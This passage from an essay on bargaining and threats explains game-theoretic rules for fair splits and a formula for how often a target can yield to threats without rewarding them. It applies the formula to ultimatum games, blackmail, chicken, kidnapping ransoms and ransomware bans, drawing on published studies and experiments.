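The weights wA and wB convert the two parties' utilities into an imaginary currency, at the rate at which the parties could trade one's utility for the other's near that deal, so the rule doesn't depend on the scale used for each party's utility. Nash's solution uses the same kind of currency but equalizes the parties' gains over the disagreement outcome, so it changes whenever that outcome gets worse for one of them. The ROSE value changes only if the disagreement outcome affects the most that a party could demand. A lawsuit doesn't let A demand more than the whole grant, so the split stays at 5 each. But if B has an honest alternative worth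 6, A can demand at most 4, and the ROSE value gives B 8, as Nash's solution does.

For games in which the players can act separately and pay each other, the two-player formula is:

A's value = ½ × (T + SA − SB)

T is the largest total that the players could produce together. For each strategy that A could commit to, we take the largest total the pair could still reach and subtract the most that B could get by acting only in its own interest. SA is the largest of these differences, and SB is defined the same way with the roles reversed. If A commits to burning down B's shed whatever B does, the total and B's best result fall by the same amount, so A gains nothing.

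Threats that depend on B's response are harder to exclude. Suppose B has another offer worth 2. A can then demand at most 8, and the ROSE value gives A 4. If A can bind itself to sue whenever B walks away, walking away is worth −2 to B, so A can demand all 10 and its share rises to 5. Diffractor acknowledged that such threats still benefit the threatener, but the size of the benefit depends on what the threatener could gain, not on how much damage they could do. Making the lawsuit three times as harmful would not raise A's share above 5.

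The proposal has other gaps. Diffractor proved that it is the only solution meeting a short list of conditions when just one player can act and the other can only pay, but had no equally satisfying proof for the general case. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE values. The answer can also depend on how we describe the game. Suppose a baker can either give a loaf to his only customer, who values it at 4 dollars, or throw it away. If we describe this as a game in which only the baker acts and the customer can pay him, the ROSE price is about a cent, because he gains nothing by throwing the loaf away. If we describe it as a deal that both must approve, the price is 2 dollars. We therefore have to decide whether withholding the loaf is a threat or a hard bargain before we can apply the formula.

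### Can the numbers settle what is fair?

Some people on LessWrong doubt that any formula could settle the question, because they think fairness has to come from outside the game. For example, two people dividing food might disagree because one thinks taller people should get more and the other thinks heavier people should. If the first is taller and the second heavier, each will sincerely reject the other's offer, and the payoffs don't show who is right. On this view, we should study how agents form ideas of fairness and how to make those ideas compatible.

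The best reply comes from *Ultimatum Game*, which argues that incentives can sustain a standard of fairness even if nobody can derive it. If most people regard 5 dollars out of 10 as fair and ensure that nobody profits by offering them less, someone who insists on 7 will lose too many deals to benefit, and someone who settles for 3 gives up money they could have had. Fairness then works like a Schelling point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

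This explains why a shared standard lasts, but not which standard people should share. The same incentives would support a custom of giving the proposer 9 dollars, if everyone thought that fair. Symmetry makes an equal split the natural choice when two strangers divide 10 dollars. The food dispute has no such symmetry, so the doubters seem right about cases like it.

### Choosing a standard

A target that has to choose should start with the disagreement outcome, since an inflated one can distort the result of almost any method. It should ask what each party would do if the talks failed and that party had no hope of influencing anyone. By that test, A's lawsuit doesn't count, but B's offer from another funder does. A commenter on Diffractor's post suggested using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but noted that we never observe the conflicts we avoid. The target can at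 least look at similar talks that failed.

If the parties are dividing money and neither is desperate for it, splitting the gain over that outcome equally is a good default. It is easy to explain, and the other side could have reached it independently. When the methods disagree, as they do when the foundation limits A to 6, the target should treat their answers as a range and choose a figure it would also defend if it were the other party. A charity won't be convincing if it favours Nash's solution when it is the limited party and the ROSE value when it isn't. It helps to choose before any demand arrives.

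Two parties who propose different splits can also bargain over the difference. If A claims 5 of 10 and B thinks A should get 3, they already agree that A should get at least 3 and B at least 5. They can each take that much and split the remaining 2 equally, so that A gets 4 and B gets 6. But a party can get more by exaggerating its claim, so each should accept only claims that follow from a rule the other would apply to itself. If this fails too, they can still look for safe Pareto improvements, which, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, don't require agents to agree on what is fair.

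## Working out how often to give in

Once a target has identified a threat and decided what it considers fair, it can calculate how often to give in. It needs three numbers, all of them about the threatener:

- f is what the threatener gets if it makes no threat. In a bargain, this is its fair share.
- g is what the threatener gets if it makes the threat and the target yields.
- e is what the threatener gets if it makes the threat and the target refuses.

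Normally g is the largest and e the smallest. If the target gives in with probability p, a threatener gets on average

p × g + (1 − p) × e

The threat doesn't pay if this is less than f. Subtracting e from both sides gives p × (g − e) < f − e, so the condition is

p < (f − e) / (g − e)

The right-hand side is the limit, the highest probability with which the target can give in without encouraging threats. The limit is four in five if a threatener risks losing 4 for the chance to gain 1, and one in five if it risks losing 1 for the chance to gain 4.

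This is algebra applied to Samin's policy, which he explained through examples. Unless attributed to someone, the figures below for extortion, unknown payoffs and repeated demands are also calculated from the formula, not taken from published results.

In *Abadarian Trades*, Udell (2022) recommended accepting a split less often the more unfair it is, so that a worse offer always earns the proposer less on average. In a comment on the post, Tom Shlomi gave a simpler version of the formula for bargains in which a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing, so that e is 0 and the limit is f / g. In his example, a fair deal would give each side 10 dollars, but the proposer offers one that gives her 15 and the target 4. The target should accept slightly less than two thirds of the time.

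The target's own losses don't appear in the formula, because the threatener's incentive depends only on the threatener's payoffs and the chance of success. A target with more to lose has more reason to give in, but that doesn't raise the limit. The target also never has to compare its own utility with the threatener's, since doubling f, g and e leaves the limit unchanged.

### Why the target should stay below the limit

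At the limit, the threatener does equally well with and without the threat. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, came close to the random policy but set the acceptance rate exactly at this limit. In Yudkowsky's example, a fair result gives both agents 12 points and a breakdown gives both 8. The commenter suggested that the target accept a deal of 11 for itself and 13 for the opponent 80 per cent of the time. The opponent would then average exactly 12 and the target 10.4. Yudkowsky called this exploitable, because the target does worse than under the fair deal and the opponent does not. The commenter replied that the target could easily make the opponent do slightly worse too.

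Another commenter on the same post explained why a tie is dangerous. Some agents, whom he called pirates, choose whichever of two equally good options is worse for everyone else. Others might give up a little to see someone else lose, so the target's margin has to be larger than the amount they would give up. A wider margin also protects against threateners who slightly overestimate their chances, but it makes the target refuse more often when someone threatens anyway.

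### Low offers in the ultimatum game

In the 10-dollar game, a responder who considers an equal split fair sets f at 5. An offer of q dollars leaves the proposer with 10 − q if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise, so the limit is 5 / (10 − q). The table shows the responder's average payoff in dollars under this policy and two simpler ones.

| Offer | Limit | Accepting at the limit | Refusing all unfair offers | Accepting with probability equal to the share |
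|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always accept | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 5/6 (83%) | 3.33 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 5/7 (71%) | 2.14 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5/8 (63%) | 1.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 5/9 (56%) | 0.56 | 0 | 0.10 |

At the limit, the proposer averages 5 dollars whatever she offers up to 5. *Ultimatum Game* gives a version with a margin, in which the responder accepts an offer below 5 with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

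The responder still accepts 4 dollars about 83 per cent of the time. But the proposer now averages about 4.99 dollars from offering 4 and 4.97 from offering 1, so she does slightly worse the less she offers. Losing three cents compared with a fair offer is not much of a deterrent, and a proposer who thinks the responder might accept low offers more often than it claims will probably make one. With an exponent of 2 instead of 1.01, the responder would accept 4 dollars 69 per cent of the time. Offering 4 would then cost the proposer 83 cents on average compared with a fair offer, but the responder's own average would fall from 3.33 dollars to 2.78.

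The last column comes from a reader of Samin's post, who suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, so an offer of 4 dollars out of 10 would be accepted 40 per cent of the time. The proposer still does best by offering half. Samin agreed that this works, but pointed out that his own policy accepts much more often without becoming exploitable. The reader's rule rejects even a fair offer half the time, so both players average 2.50 dollars instead of 5.

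Responders also can't get more than a fair share by lowering the odds that they accept. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder shouldn't accept with probability equal to the square of the share, to push offers above half. The proposer would then do best to offer two thirds, but the responder would accept this only four times in nine and average 2.96 dollars. Another commenter pointed out that the responder would have done better by being fair.

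Another objection in the same discussion was that accepting low offers at random cannot persuade a rational proposer to offer more than they would if low offers were always refused, and might tempt an optimistic one to offer less. This is true. If every proposer understood the responder's policy and agreed with its idea of fairness, always refusing would work just as well and be simpler. The random policy helps only when some proposers make low offers anyway.

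The proposer can use the same policy when the responder demands too much. If the responder will accept only 9 dollars, the proposer can offer 9 with a probability slightly below 5/9 and otherwise offer an amount the responder will reject. *Ultimatum Game* gives the example of offering 9 half the time and 1 the other half. The responder then averages 4.50, less than it would have got by accepting 5.

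### A game of chicken

Samin's second example shows how the policy works when a refusal hurts both sides. Two drivers race towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each gets −100. Samin took 2 points each as the fair result, since the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2.

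If the other driver instead commits to driving straight, f is 2, g is 5 and e is −100. The limit is 102/105, or about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, the threatener averages 1.85 points, slightly less than the 2 he could have had. A crash would be so bad for him that a 3 per cent chance of one makes the threat a mistake.

If someone makes the threat anyway, the target averages −3.97. It usually swerves and loses 1 point, but the rare crashes lower its average by about 3 more. Always swerving would get it −1 and never swerving would get it −100, so the policy does almost as well as surrender and far better than flat refusal.

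But this depends on the threatener having as much to lose as the target. Suppose he drives a lorry and would lose only 10 points in a crash. The limit falls to 12/15, or 80 per cent. The target now has to risk a crash one time in five, and averages −20.8 points.

We can work out this cost for any threat. At the limit, the target refuses with probability (g − f) / (g − e). If each refusal costs it t more than yielding would, then refusing costs it on average

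(g − f) × t / (g − e)

The target therefore loses a lot under this policy when a refusal hurts the target much more than the threatener. Against the ordinary car, the ratio t / (g − e) is 99/105 and the target loses about 2.8 points from refusals. Against the lorry, the ratio is 99/15 and the target loses 19.8 points.

### Pure extortion

An extortionist has no fair share of the target's money. If G is the size of the demand, k the cost of making the threat and c the cost of carrying it out, then:

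- Without the threat, the extortionist gets f = 0.
- If the target pays, he gets g = G − k.
- If the target refuses, he gets e = −k − c.

Substituting these into the formula gives

p < (c + k) / (G + c)

In the opening blackmail case, the enemy demands 10 bitcoins and would lose the equivalent of 20 by publishing the secret. If the mechanism costs nothing to build, the limit is 20/30, or two thirds. A target that follows the policy and is still threatened pays 10 bitcoins two thirds of the time and loses 50 the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 23. It would lose 10 by always paying and 50 by always refusing.

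If a target who always paid would face this threat every time, the policy is worth adopting only if it prevents more than 57 per cent of such threats. If publication would cost the target 5,000 bitcoins instead of 50, the limit would still be two thirds, but the policy would have to prevent more than 99.4 per cent of threats to be better than always paying. A target with that much at stake needs very good evidence that the threatener will take its policy into account before adopting it.

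The target also loses a lot when the threat would cost the enemy little to carry out. If the enemy would lose only half a bitcoin by publishing, the limit falls to about 5 per cent and the target loses 48 bitcoin on average, barely less than if it always refused. If the threat costs nothing to make or carry out, any chance of payment would make it profitable, so the target must always refuse. For example, someone who sends thousands of blackmail emails at no cost can make a living even if very few people pay.

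The cost of making the threat counts only once. Suppose building the mechanism costs the enemy 5 bitcoins and publication costs him nothing, so the target can give in to a demand for 10 up to half the time. If the target pays and the enemy uses the same mechanism to demand another 10, the second demand costs him nothing more, so the target must refuse it.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since both sides would rather agree on a payment than see the threat carried out. This is why one formula covers both. But, as with the charity's lawsuit, the target must not let the threat change what it considers fair. Avoiding publication would save the two sides 70 bitcoins in total. If the target considered an equal split of that saving fair, it would be willing to pay 15, so it would meet a demand for 10 every time.

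*Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes a similar calculation for hostage-taking. In its model, a government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that a kidnapping fails. The terrorists then attack if their expected payoff is positive. Security lowers that payoff, so a well-protected target can give in more often without making kidnapping worthwhile. For example, suppose the group gains 10 from a ransom, loses nothing by carrying out its threat, and loses 20 if the kidnapping fails. To deter the group, the government must never pay if no kidnappings fail, but it can pay slightly less than half the time if one in five fails.

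In the model, some groups will attack even if the government never gives in. Sandler and Arce point out that fanatical groups may gain publicity or martyrdom even when the government refuses or the kidnapping fails. In the formula, a benefit from carrying out the threat makes c negative. Once this benefit exceeds the cost of making the threat, the limit on the probability of giving in falls below zero, and the government has to rely on prevention.

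A target also has to follow the result of the roll. Sandler and Arce observe that a government that has promised never to negotiate may regret it if terrorists capture someone important enough, because refusing is then worse for it than conceding. A target who has rolled a refusal faces the same temptation, and outsiders can't tell from a single concession whether the target cheated. To partly address this, the employee who used the policy in his performance review offered to use a random number generator and give his boss a hash of its starting value in advance. A hash is a short code that would have let the boss check later that the employee hadn't changed the starting value, but the boss didn't think this was necessary.

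### Accepting a worse deal without rolling a die

A target that follows Yudkowsky's 2013 rule doesn't need to randomize. It accepts less than its fair share only if the opponent also gets less than its own fair share. If 12 points each would be fair, for example, the target could accept 10 while the opponent gets 11. The target prepares a list of increasingly bad deals, which in Yudkowsky's example starts at 100 points each, then gives the target 98 and the opponent 99, then 96 and 98. The list stops well before the deals become as bad as a breakdown in negotiations. The opponent makes a similar list from its own starting point, and the two should be able to agree on a deal unless one of them has a very distorted view of what is fair.

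The 2013 rule works only when some of the possible deals waste something, and in many situations none do. In the ultimatum game, an offer of 4 dollars always leaves the proposer with 6. The responder could accept it under the 2013 rule only if the proposer agreed to throw away more than a dollar. Refusing at random has the same effect on the proposer's average payoff, so the newer policy works even when the only choices are to accept or refuse.

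It can also waste less. Suppose the opponent insists on 11 points for the target and 13 for itself. If the target accepts slightly less than 80 per cent of the time, it averages about 10.4 points and the opponent about 12, which both should prefer to a certain deal of 10 and 11. But averages don't help much if a breakdown would be a catastrophe that happens only once. A cautious target might then reasonably accept a suitable wasteful deal, if one exists, to avoid the risk.

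### When both sides are honest but disagree

Suppose the proposer sincerely believes that she deserves 6 dollars and the responder believes that an equal split is fair. She offers 4, and the responder accepts slightly less than five times in six. They lose about one deal in six, so their average total falls from 10 dollars to about 8.33, of which she gets 5 and the responder 3.33. If the responder always refused, both would get nothing. If they disagree by one cent, they lose about one deal in 500.

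Larger disagreements cost much more. If each player claims 8 dollars, the proposer offers 2. The responder thinks that the proposer deserves only 2, so it accepts slightly less than one time in four. On average, the proposer gets about 2 dollars and the responder about 50 cents. This is a good reason not to exaggerate one's fair share when the other side may be doing the same.

If the players can talk first, they can waste less. Stuart Armstrong suggested, in the comments on the 2013 post, that each player should get what the *other* considers that player's fair share. The proposer who thinks 6:4 is fair would get 5 dollars, the responder would get 4, and they would throw away 1. Shlomi described a lottery with almost the same result. The players would use the proposer's split 50 per cent of the time and the responder's 40 per cent, and would make no deal in the remaining 10 per cent, compared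 with one in six without talking. The lottery also takes a small amount from each player, so that being unfair leaves a player slightly worse off.

Armstrong's version adds no extra penalty for unfairness, so each player's view of fairness affects only what the other player gets. Another commenter pointed out that a player could therefore threaten to adopt a harsher view at no cost to itself. Armstrong agreed, and thought the danger was greatest if the players could negotiate about their views. A small penalty makes such threats costly, but it also wastes a little more money whenever two honest players disagree.

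One reader of Samin's post worried that people might disagree so much about complicated real situations that the policy would do almost as badly as never giving in. People could avoid this by changing their idea of fairness when others keep rejecting their offers, but then others could exploit them by rejecting fair offers. Samin thought that children learning to deal with one another might adjust this way, but that adults dealing with strangers probably shouldn't, and certainly not towards an asymmetric split. That seems too strict if the other side offers an argument. A buyer has a reason to reconsider if the seller shows that she did most of the work, but not if she merely keeps saying no.

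### When the target doesn't know the threatener's payoffs

So far we have assumed that the target knows f, g and e. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art and not a matter of logic, because it depends on subjective estimates of payoffs and risks. The target also has to rely on such estimates when it tries to work out a limit.

Samin advises never giving in to a threat if the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. With some information, the target can calculate the limit for every plausible set of payoffs and give in with a probability no higher than the lowest, which is certain not to encourage the threat. Suppose the blackmailer who demands 10 bitcoins would lose between 5 and 20 by publishing. The limit is then between one third and two thirds, and the target should use one third. If the blackmailer might lose nothing by publishing, the target should always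 refuse.

If the threat comes anyway, a cautious target who gives in one third of the time loses about 37 bitcoins on average, compared with 23 at two thirds. A commenter on *Abadarian Trades* suggested that a target could choose its odds of giving in according to how likely it thinks each set of payoffs is. Suppose 90 per cent of blackmailers would lose 20 by publishing and 10 per cent would lose 5. A target who gives in slightly less than two thirds of the time deters the first group but not the second. This is better than the cautious policy only if more than about 15 per cent of the blackmailers who should be deterred make their threats regardless. Otherwise the target should keep to the lowest limit.

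Threateners can also lie about their payoffs. In the discussion of Udell's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a proposer could misrepresent its preferences so that a gullible target would often accept an unfair deal. Shlomi replied that such lies are a problem for every efficient way of bargaining, and that he didn't think this policy was especially vulnerable to them.

Under this policy, an extortionist benefits from seeming to have a lot to lose. A blackmailer who would lose only 5 bitcoins by publishing, but convinces the target that he would lose 20, can expect the target to pay about two thirds of the time, which earns him 5 bitcoins on average. The lie could backfire, since a target who believes it may also doubt that he will publish. Still, the target should give little weight to what a threatener says he would lose by carrying out the threat, and should rely on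 losses it can check.

### When the threatener can ask again

Most negotiations, unlike the ultimatum game, can continue after an offer is refused. One reader of Samin's post described a proposer who starts with a terrible offer and improves it slightly after each refusal. Suppose the proposer offers 1 dollar, then 2, and so on up to 5, and the responder treats every offer separately. The responder accepts the first offer with probability 5/9, the second with probability 5/8 if it gets that far, and so on. On average, the proposer gets 8.33 dollars and the responder gets 1.67.

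The reader suggested that after rejecting one unfair offer, the responder should refuse to consider any others. Samin replied that he could still exploit this rule. He would open with 9 dollars for himself and 1 for the responder, which the responder would accept about half the time. If it refused, he would offer an equal split, which it would accept. He would average about 7 dollars and leave the responder with 3.

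The responder's mistake was to calculate its odds as though a refusal would leave the proposer with nothing, so that e was 0. If she can still get 5 after a refusal, e is 5, the same as f, and the formula gives a limit of zero. A responder who is willing to accept a fair offer later must therefore reject every unfair offer before it.

Samin proposed two repairs. In the first, the responder automatically rejects the first offer, explains the policy, and tells the proposer that if her next offer is unfair and is randomly rejected, she will get no more chances. In the second, the two haggle as usual, with the responder making counteroffers that favour the responder, until the proposer stops improving her offer. The responder then decides at random, once, whether to accept her best offer. Both repairs work only if a random rejection really ends the talks. Otherwise, the proposer can gain by pretending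 that 4 dollars is her best offer. If she comes back with 5 whenever 4 is refused, and the responder accepts, she averages 5.83 dollars.

A proposer may also be able to try someone else. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that the target must take account of the other side's alternatives, giving the example of a buyer who accepts half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price and then gets the same deal next door. Suppose a proposer needs only one deal and can approach two responders, each with 10 dollars to divide. If both accept an offer of 4 dollars five times in six, she again averages 5.83 dollars. To keep her from gaining by making an unfair offer, each responder has to accept it less than about 59 per cent of the time. The more people she can approach, the lower this figure becomes.

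The hardest objection to ending the talks for good is that people sometimes have honest reasons to improve an offer. The same reader imagined a seller who rejects a buyer's price, tries to sell elsewhere, does worse than expected and comes back with better terms. Either side might also learn more about what the goods are worth. If the target refuses to reopen talks, both sides lose a beneficial deal. But the reader could not find a policy that allowed for these cases and couldn't be exploited, because the target often can't distinguish new information from a bargaining tactic.

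The target can allow some exceptions if it includes them in the calculation. Let r be the chance that it will accept a fair offer after rejecting an unfair one. In the 10-dollar game, the proposer can then expect 5r after a refusal, and the limit for an offer of q becomes

(5 − 5r) / (10 − q − 5r)

If the responder reopens talks one time in ten, it can accept an offer of 1 dollar up to 53 per cent of the time instead of 56. If it reopens them half the time, the limit falls to 38 per cent. Rare exceptions therefore lower the limit only slightly, as long as the proposer can't control when they happen.

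A target could, for example, agree in advance to reopen talks if a published market price changes by more than a set amount. It should be much more reluctant to reopen them when the proposer says that another buyer has withdrawn, since she could say this after every refusal. Even a true claim can be a tactic if she knew about the other buyer from the start and mentioned it only after her first offer failed.

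## Checking whether refusal deters in practice

The calculations so far assume that the threatener responds to how likely the target is to give in. This requires the threatener to know the target's policy, believe that the target will keep to it, and be able to tell this target from others who would give in. A blackmailer who has never heard of the policy, or who thinks it is a bluff, will make the same threats as before. Even a well-known and sincere policy can fail if the blackmailer can't tell which targets hold it.

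### When targets look alike

Suppose a successful threat earns 100, attempting it costs 20 and carrying it out costs another 10. By the extortion formula, a target can give in up to about 27 per cent of the time. But if a threatener can't tell one target from another, only the average across all of them matters. If a share y of targets yield, each threat earns on average

100y − 20 − 10(1 − y) = 110y − 30

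The threatener therefore gains from making threats as long as more than about 27 per cent of targets yield, so refusal deters nothing until about 73 per cent of targets refuse. If 60 per cent yield, the threatener earns 36 per threat on average. One more refuser among a thousand targets would reduce this to 35.89, so the new refuser would face as many threats as before and would now suffer the harm each time.

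Once more than 73 per cent of targets refuse, threats are no longer worth making against anyone, including the targets who would have given in. Those targets are protected by other people's refusals, but if too many others join them, the threats will start again. Giving in at random doesn't avoid this problem, because a threatener who can't tell targets apart faces the same odds whether everyone yields a quarter of the time or a quarter of people always yield.

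A refuser can announce its policy, but targets who intend to pay can make the same announcement. Suppose half of all targets would refuse and say so. If more than three in eight of the other half falsely make the same announcement, threatening targets who have made it is still profitable. Honest refusers need a signal that is hard to fake, such as a record of past refusals or a law against paying.

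Evolutionary models of the ultimatum game suggest that recognition also helps explain why people refuse at all. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) compares several such models with laboratory results. In models where proposers can't learn what a particular responder will accept, a responder who turns down a dollar loses the dollar and gains nothing. Random mutation can still produce some refusals in these models, but they predict that the most common minimum demand will be close to zero and that higher demands will be steadily rarer, which is not what experimenters find. Refusing low offers can benefit a responder if proposers can find out the lowest offer that responder will accept.

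*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when some of those refusing low offers are AI agents. In the model, 100 human proposers offer either half or a tenth of a sum to 100 human receivers, and people tend to copy whoever is doing well. The researchers added AI receivers that always reject a tenth. Fair offers took over only with about 58 of these AI receivers when people almost always copied success, but one was enough when people copied more or less at random.

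Another version of the model used AI proposers that could predict each receiver's minimum and offered half only to those who would insist on it. Fairness spread with fewer AI agents than before, because a human receiver who was willing to take a tenth was offered a tenth. This is only a model, and it assumes perfect prediction, but it shows why a strict target benefits from being easy to predict.

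### Ransoms and kidnappings

Governments that refuse to pay ransoms hope to benefit in the same way. The United States adopted its policy in March 1973, after the terrorist group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and murdered two Americans and a Belgian hours later.

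In a RAND Corporation report, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) found little historical support for the claim that the policy reduces kidnappings. A database of terrorist incidents lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The average is only about eight a year, which makes the effect of any policy difficult to see.

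He also explained why kidnappers might not be deterred. Some probably know nothing about American policy. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally disturbed, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings. Others may not believe the policy, and the United States has given them reason to doubt it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon, where kidnappers took more people while the sales continued. Some terrorists also assume that every rescue or escape is a disguised deal.

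Even a kidnapper who believes that the American government won't make concessions may expect to profit, because the government does not stop families, employers or other governments from making them. The perpetrators of 118 of the 356 kidnappings are unknown, and Jenkins thinks most were criminal gangs, which don't care who pays. Groups that want publicity will get it whether or not anyone pays.

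The best statistical evidence that concessions encourage kidnappings comes from Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They divided countries into three groups: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany and Italy. For each group, they modelled the number of kidnappings over time, letting the underlying rate change at dates estimated from the data, and examined how the rate responded when kidnappers won concessions. These successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013.

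None of the groups always gave in or always refused. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases involving Americans between 2001 and 2013, compared with 23.8 per cent for the countries known for paying. In the earlier period the American figure was 23.1 per cent. According to the study, kidnappings of Americans and Britons would have risen much more if their governments had been readier to pay.

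*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a study by the Washington think tank New America, came to a different conclusion. It covered 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016, and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137. Ransom policy seemed to matter much more after capture. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten of their hostages from the European Union, but only a third of the Britons and a quarter of the Americans.

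A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, which Jenkins also reviews, found the same pattern. Jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Western ones. Hatred of the United States may explain part of the difference, but Britain also refuses concessions, and the same groups killed 32 per cent of their British hostages.

### Why the findings conflict

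The two sides partly address different questions. New America compared nationalities, while Brandt and colleagues followed groups of countries over time. We can't learn much from comparing nationalities unless we know how many people from each country were within reach of kidnappers. Americans and Britons may top the lists because many of them work in dangerous places. A single event can also distort a country's total. In the West Point data, one kidnapping in Niger accounts for 22 Italians.

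Changes over time can mislead too. After 2001, several al-Qaeda groups operated in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. More Europeans would probably have been kidnapped there even if their governments had never paid. Payments and kidnappings would then rise together even if the payments didn't cause all of the kidnappings.

A third explanation is that kidnappers often can't choose their victims by nationality. Jenkins describes gangs that seize whoever they can and sell the hostages to terrorist groups. If a gang can't tell an American from a German until after the kidnapping, German ransoms also encourage it to seize people who turn out to be American. Paying could then cause many extra kidnappings without making German hostages more common than American ones. Loertscher and Milton allowed that ransoms might encourage groups to expand their operations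 in general. Hostages from a country that refuses to pay would still be treated worse, because their captors learn their nationality after the kidnapping.

Kidnappers can switch targets when some are obviously more likely to give in. In the early 1970s, the Argentine government took a hard line with urban guerrillas, who turned to kidnapping company executives instead. The guerrillas' ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. But Uruguay's government mostly refused, and guerrillas there kept kidnapping people, often for publicity.

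Jenkins thinks there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing deters it, though he admits that his basis for this is weak. This fits the calculation above. A large ransom can encourage anyone who hears about it, but a refusal protects only those whom kidnappers recognise as refusers. He thinks capturing kidnappers and destroying their groups matters more than whether targets give in. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because the kidnappers usually go to prison. Like better security, a high risk of prison lets targets give in more often without making kidnapping worthwhile.

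### Banning payments

One way to get past the 73 per cent mark is to make refusal compulsory. A law against paying changes the behaviour of many targets at once, without each having to convince threateners that it really will refuse. But Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a while, with little apparent effect, according to Jenkins. He warns that a ban may only drive negotiations underground, and that few prosecutors would want to charge a family for saving a relative. If kidnappers expect people to pay secretly, a ban doesn't change their chance of being paid.

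The same question arises with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays. In July 2025, the British government announced that it intended to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying. Such a ban should be easier to enforce on a hospital or a council than on a frightened family, because auditors examine an institution's accounts and its managers have less to gain personally by breaking the law.

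Whether a partial ban deters attacks depends on whether attackers distinguish between victims. Suppose the costs are the same as in the earlier example, public bodies make up a fifth of all targets and never pay, and the other targets pay half the time. An attacker who picks targets at random earns 14 per attack on average, so the attacks continue and the public bodies lose the option of buying their files back. An attacker who first checks whether a target is a public body will attack only the others and earn 25 per attack. The ban then protects public bodies such as hospitals, but mainly by sending the attackers elsewhere.

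### How people refuse low offers

Nobody knows the kidnappers' payoffs in ransom data, but in the ultimatum game experimenters set the payoffs and can measure how often people refuse. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* reports the choices of about 400 people. They accepted 98 per cent of equal splits, 45 per cent of offers of 3 dollars out of 10, 17 per cent of offers of 2 dollars and 11 per cent of offers of 1 dollar.

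The table compares the policy's limits with acceptance rates from three other groups. The first is a laboratory sample often used to illustrate the game. The other two, Kenyan farmers and American students, come from an experiment in CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, with the amounts scaled here to 10 dollars. The figures in brackets are the average dollars a proposer would earn from each offer.

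| Offer | Policy's limit | Laboratory sample | Kenyan farmers | US students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always accept | 96% (4.80) | 100% (5.00) | 100% (5.00) |
| 4 | 83% | 79% (4.74) | 96% (5.76) | 90% (5.40) |
| 3 | 71% | 45% (3.15) | 52% (3.64) | 85% (5.95) |
| 2 | 63% | 27% (2.16) | 10% (0.80) | 65% (5.20) |
| 1 | 56% | 20% (1.80) | 0% (0.00) | 60% (5.40) |

In the laboratory sample, proposers earn the most from the equal offer, but only six cents more than from the next best offer. Responders refuse lower offers much more often than the policy requires. When offered 3 dollars, they average 1.35 dollars, while a responder who accepted as often as the policy allows would average 2.14.

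This harshness could still make sense among strangers. Suppose half of all responders always accept 3 dollars, and a proposer can't tell who they are. The other half then have to accept less than 43 per cent of the time to prevent the low offer from paying. The limit of 71 per cent is right only if the proposer can recognise the responder or if everyone follows the policy.

The farmers rejected offers of 1 or 2 dollars more often than the laboratory sample did, but they accepted 4 dollars too often for an equal split to be the most profitable offer. The students accepted every offer below half more often than the limit allows, and a proposer would earn most by offering them 3 dollars. Proposers in both groups behaved as if they knew which offer paid best in their group, since about half of the farmers offered that amount, 40 per cent of the sum, and the students' most common offer was also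 the best one, 30 per cent.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the odds of refusal influence what people demand, but it isn't proof. Proposers and responders came from the same community and probably shared ideas about what was fair, so a farmer might have offered 40 per cent out of decency and the offer just happened to pay well. CORE Econ also warns against reading the results as a difference between Kenyans and Americans. When researchers ran the experiment in rural Missouri, people rejected low offers even more often than the farmers did, and almost every proposer offered half.

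People in the same group differ in how readily they accept unfair offers. In the study of 400 people, those who did better on a test of resisting an intuitive wrong answer accepted more unfair offers, with a correlation of 0.27. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of what influences responders, describes the same tendency in other research. Reflective people may work out that a dollar is better than nothing and reason no further. This doesn't hurt them in an anonymous game, but a proposer who could recognise them would offer them less.

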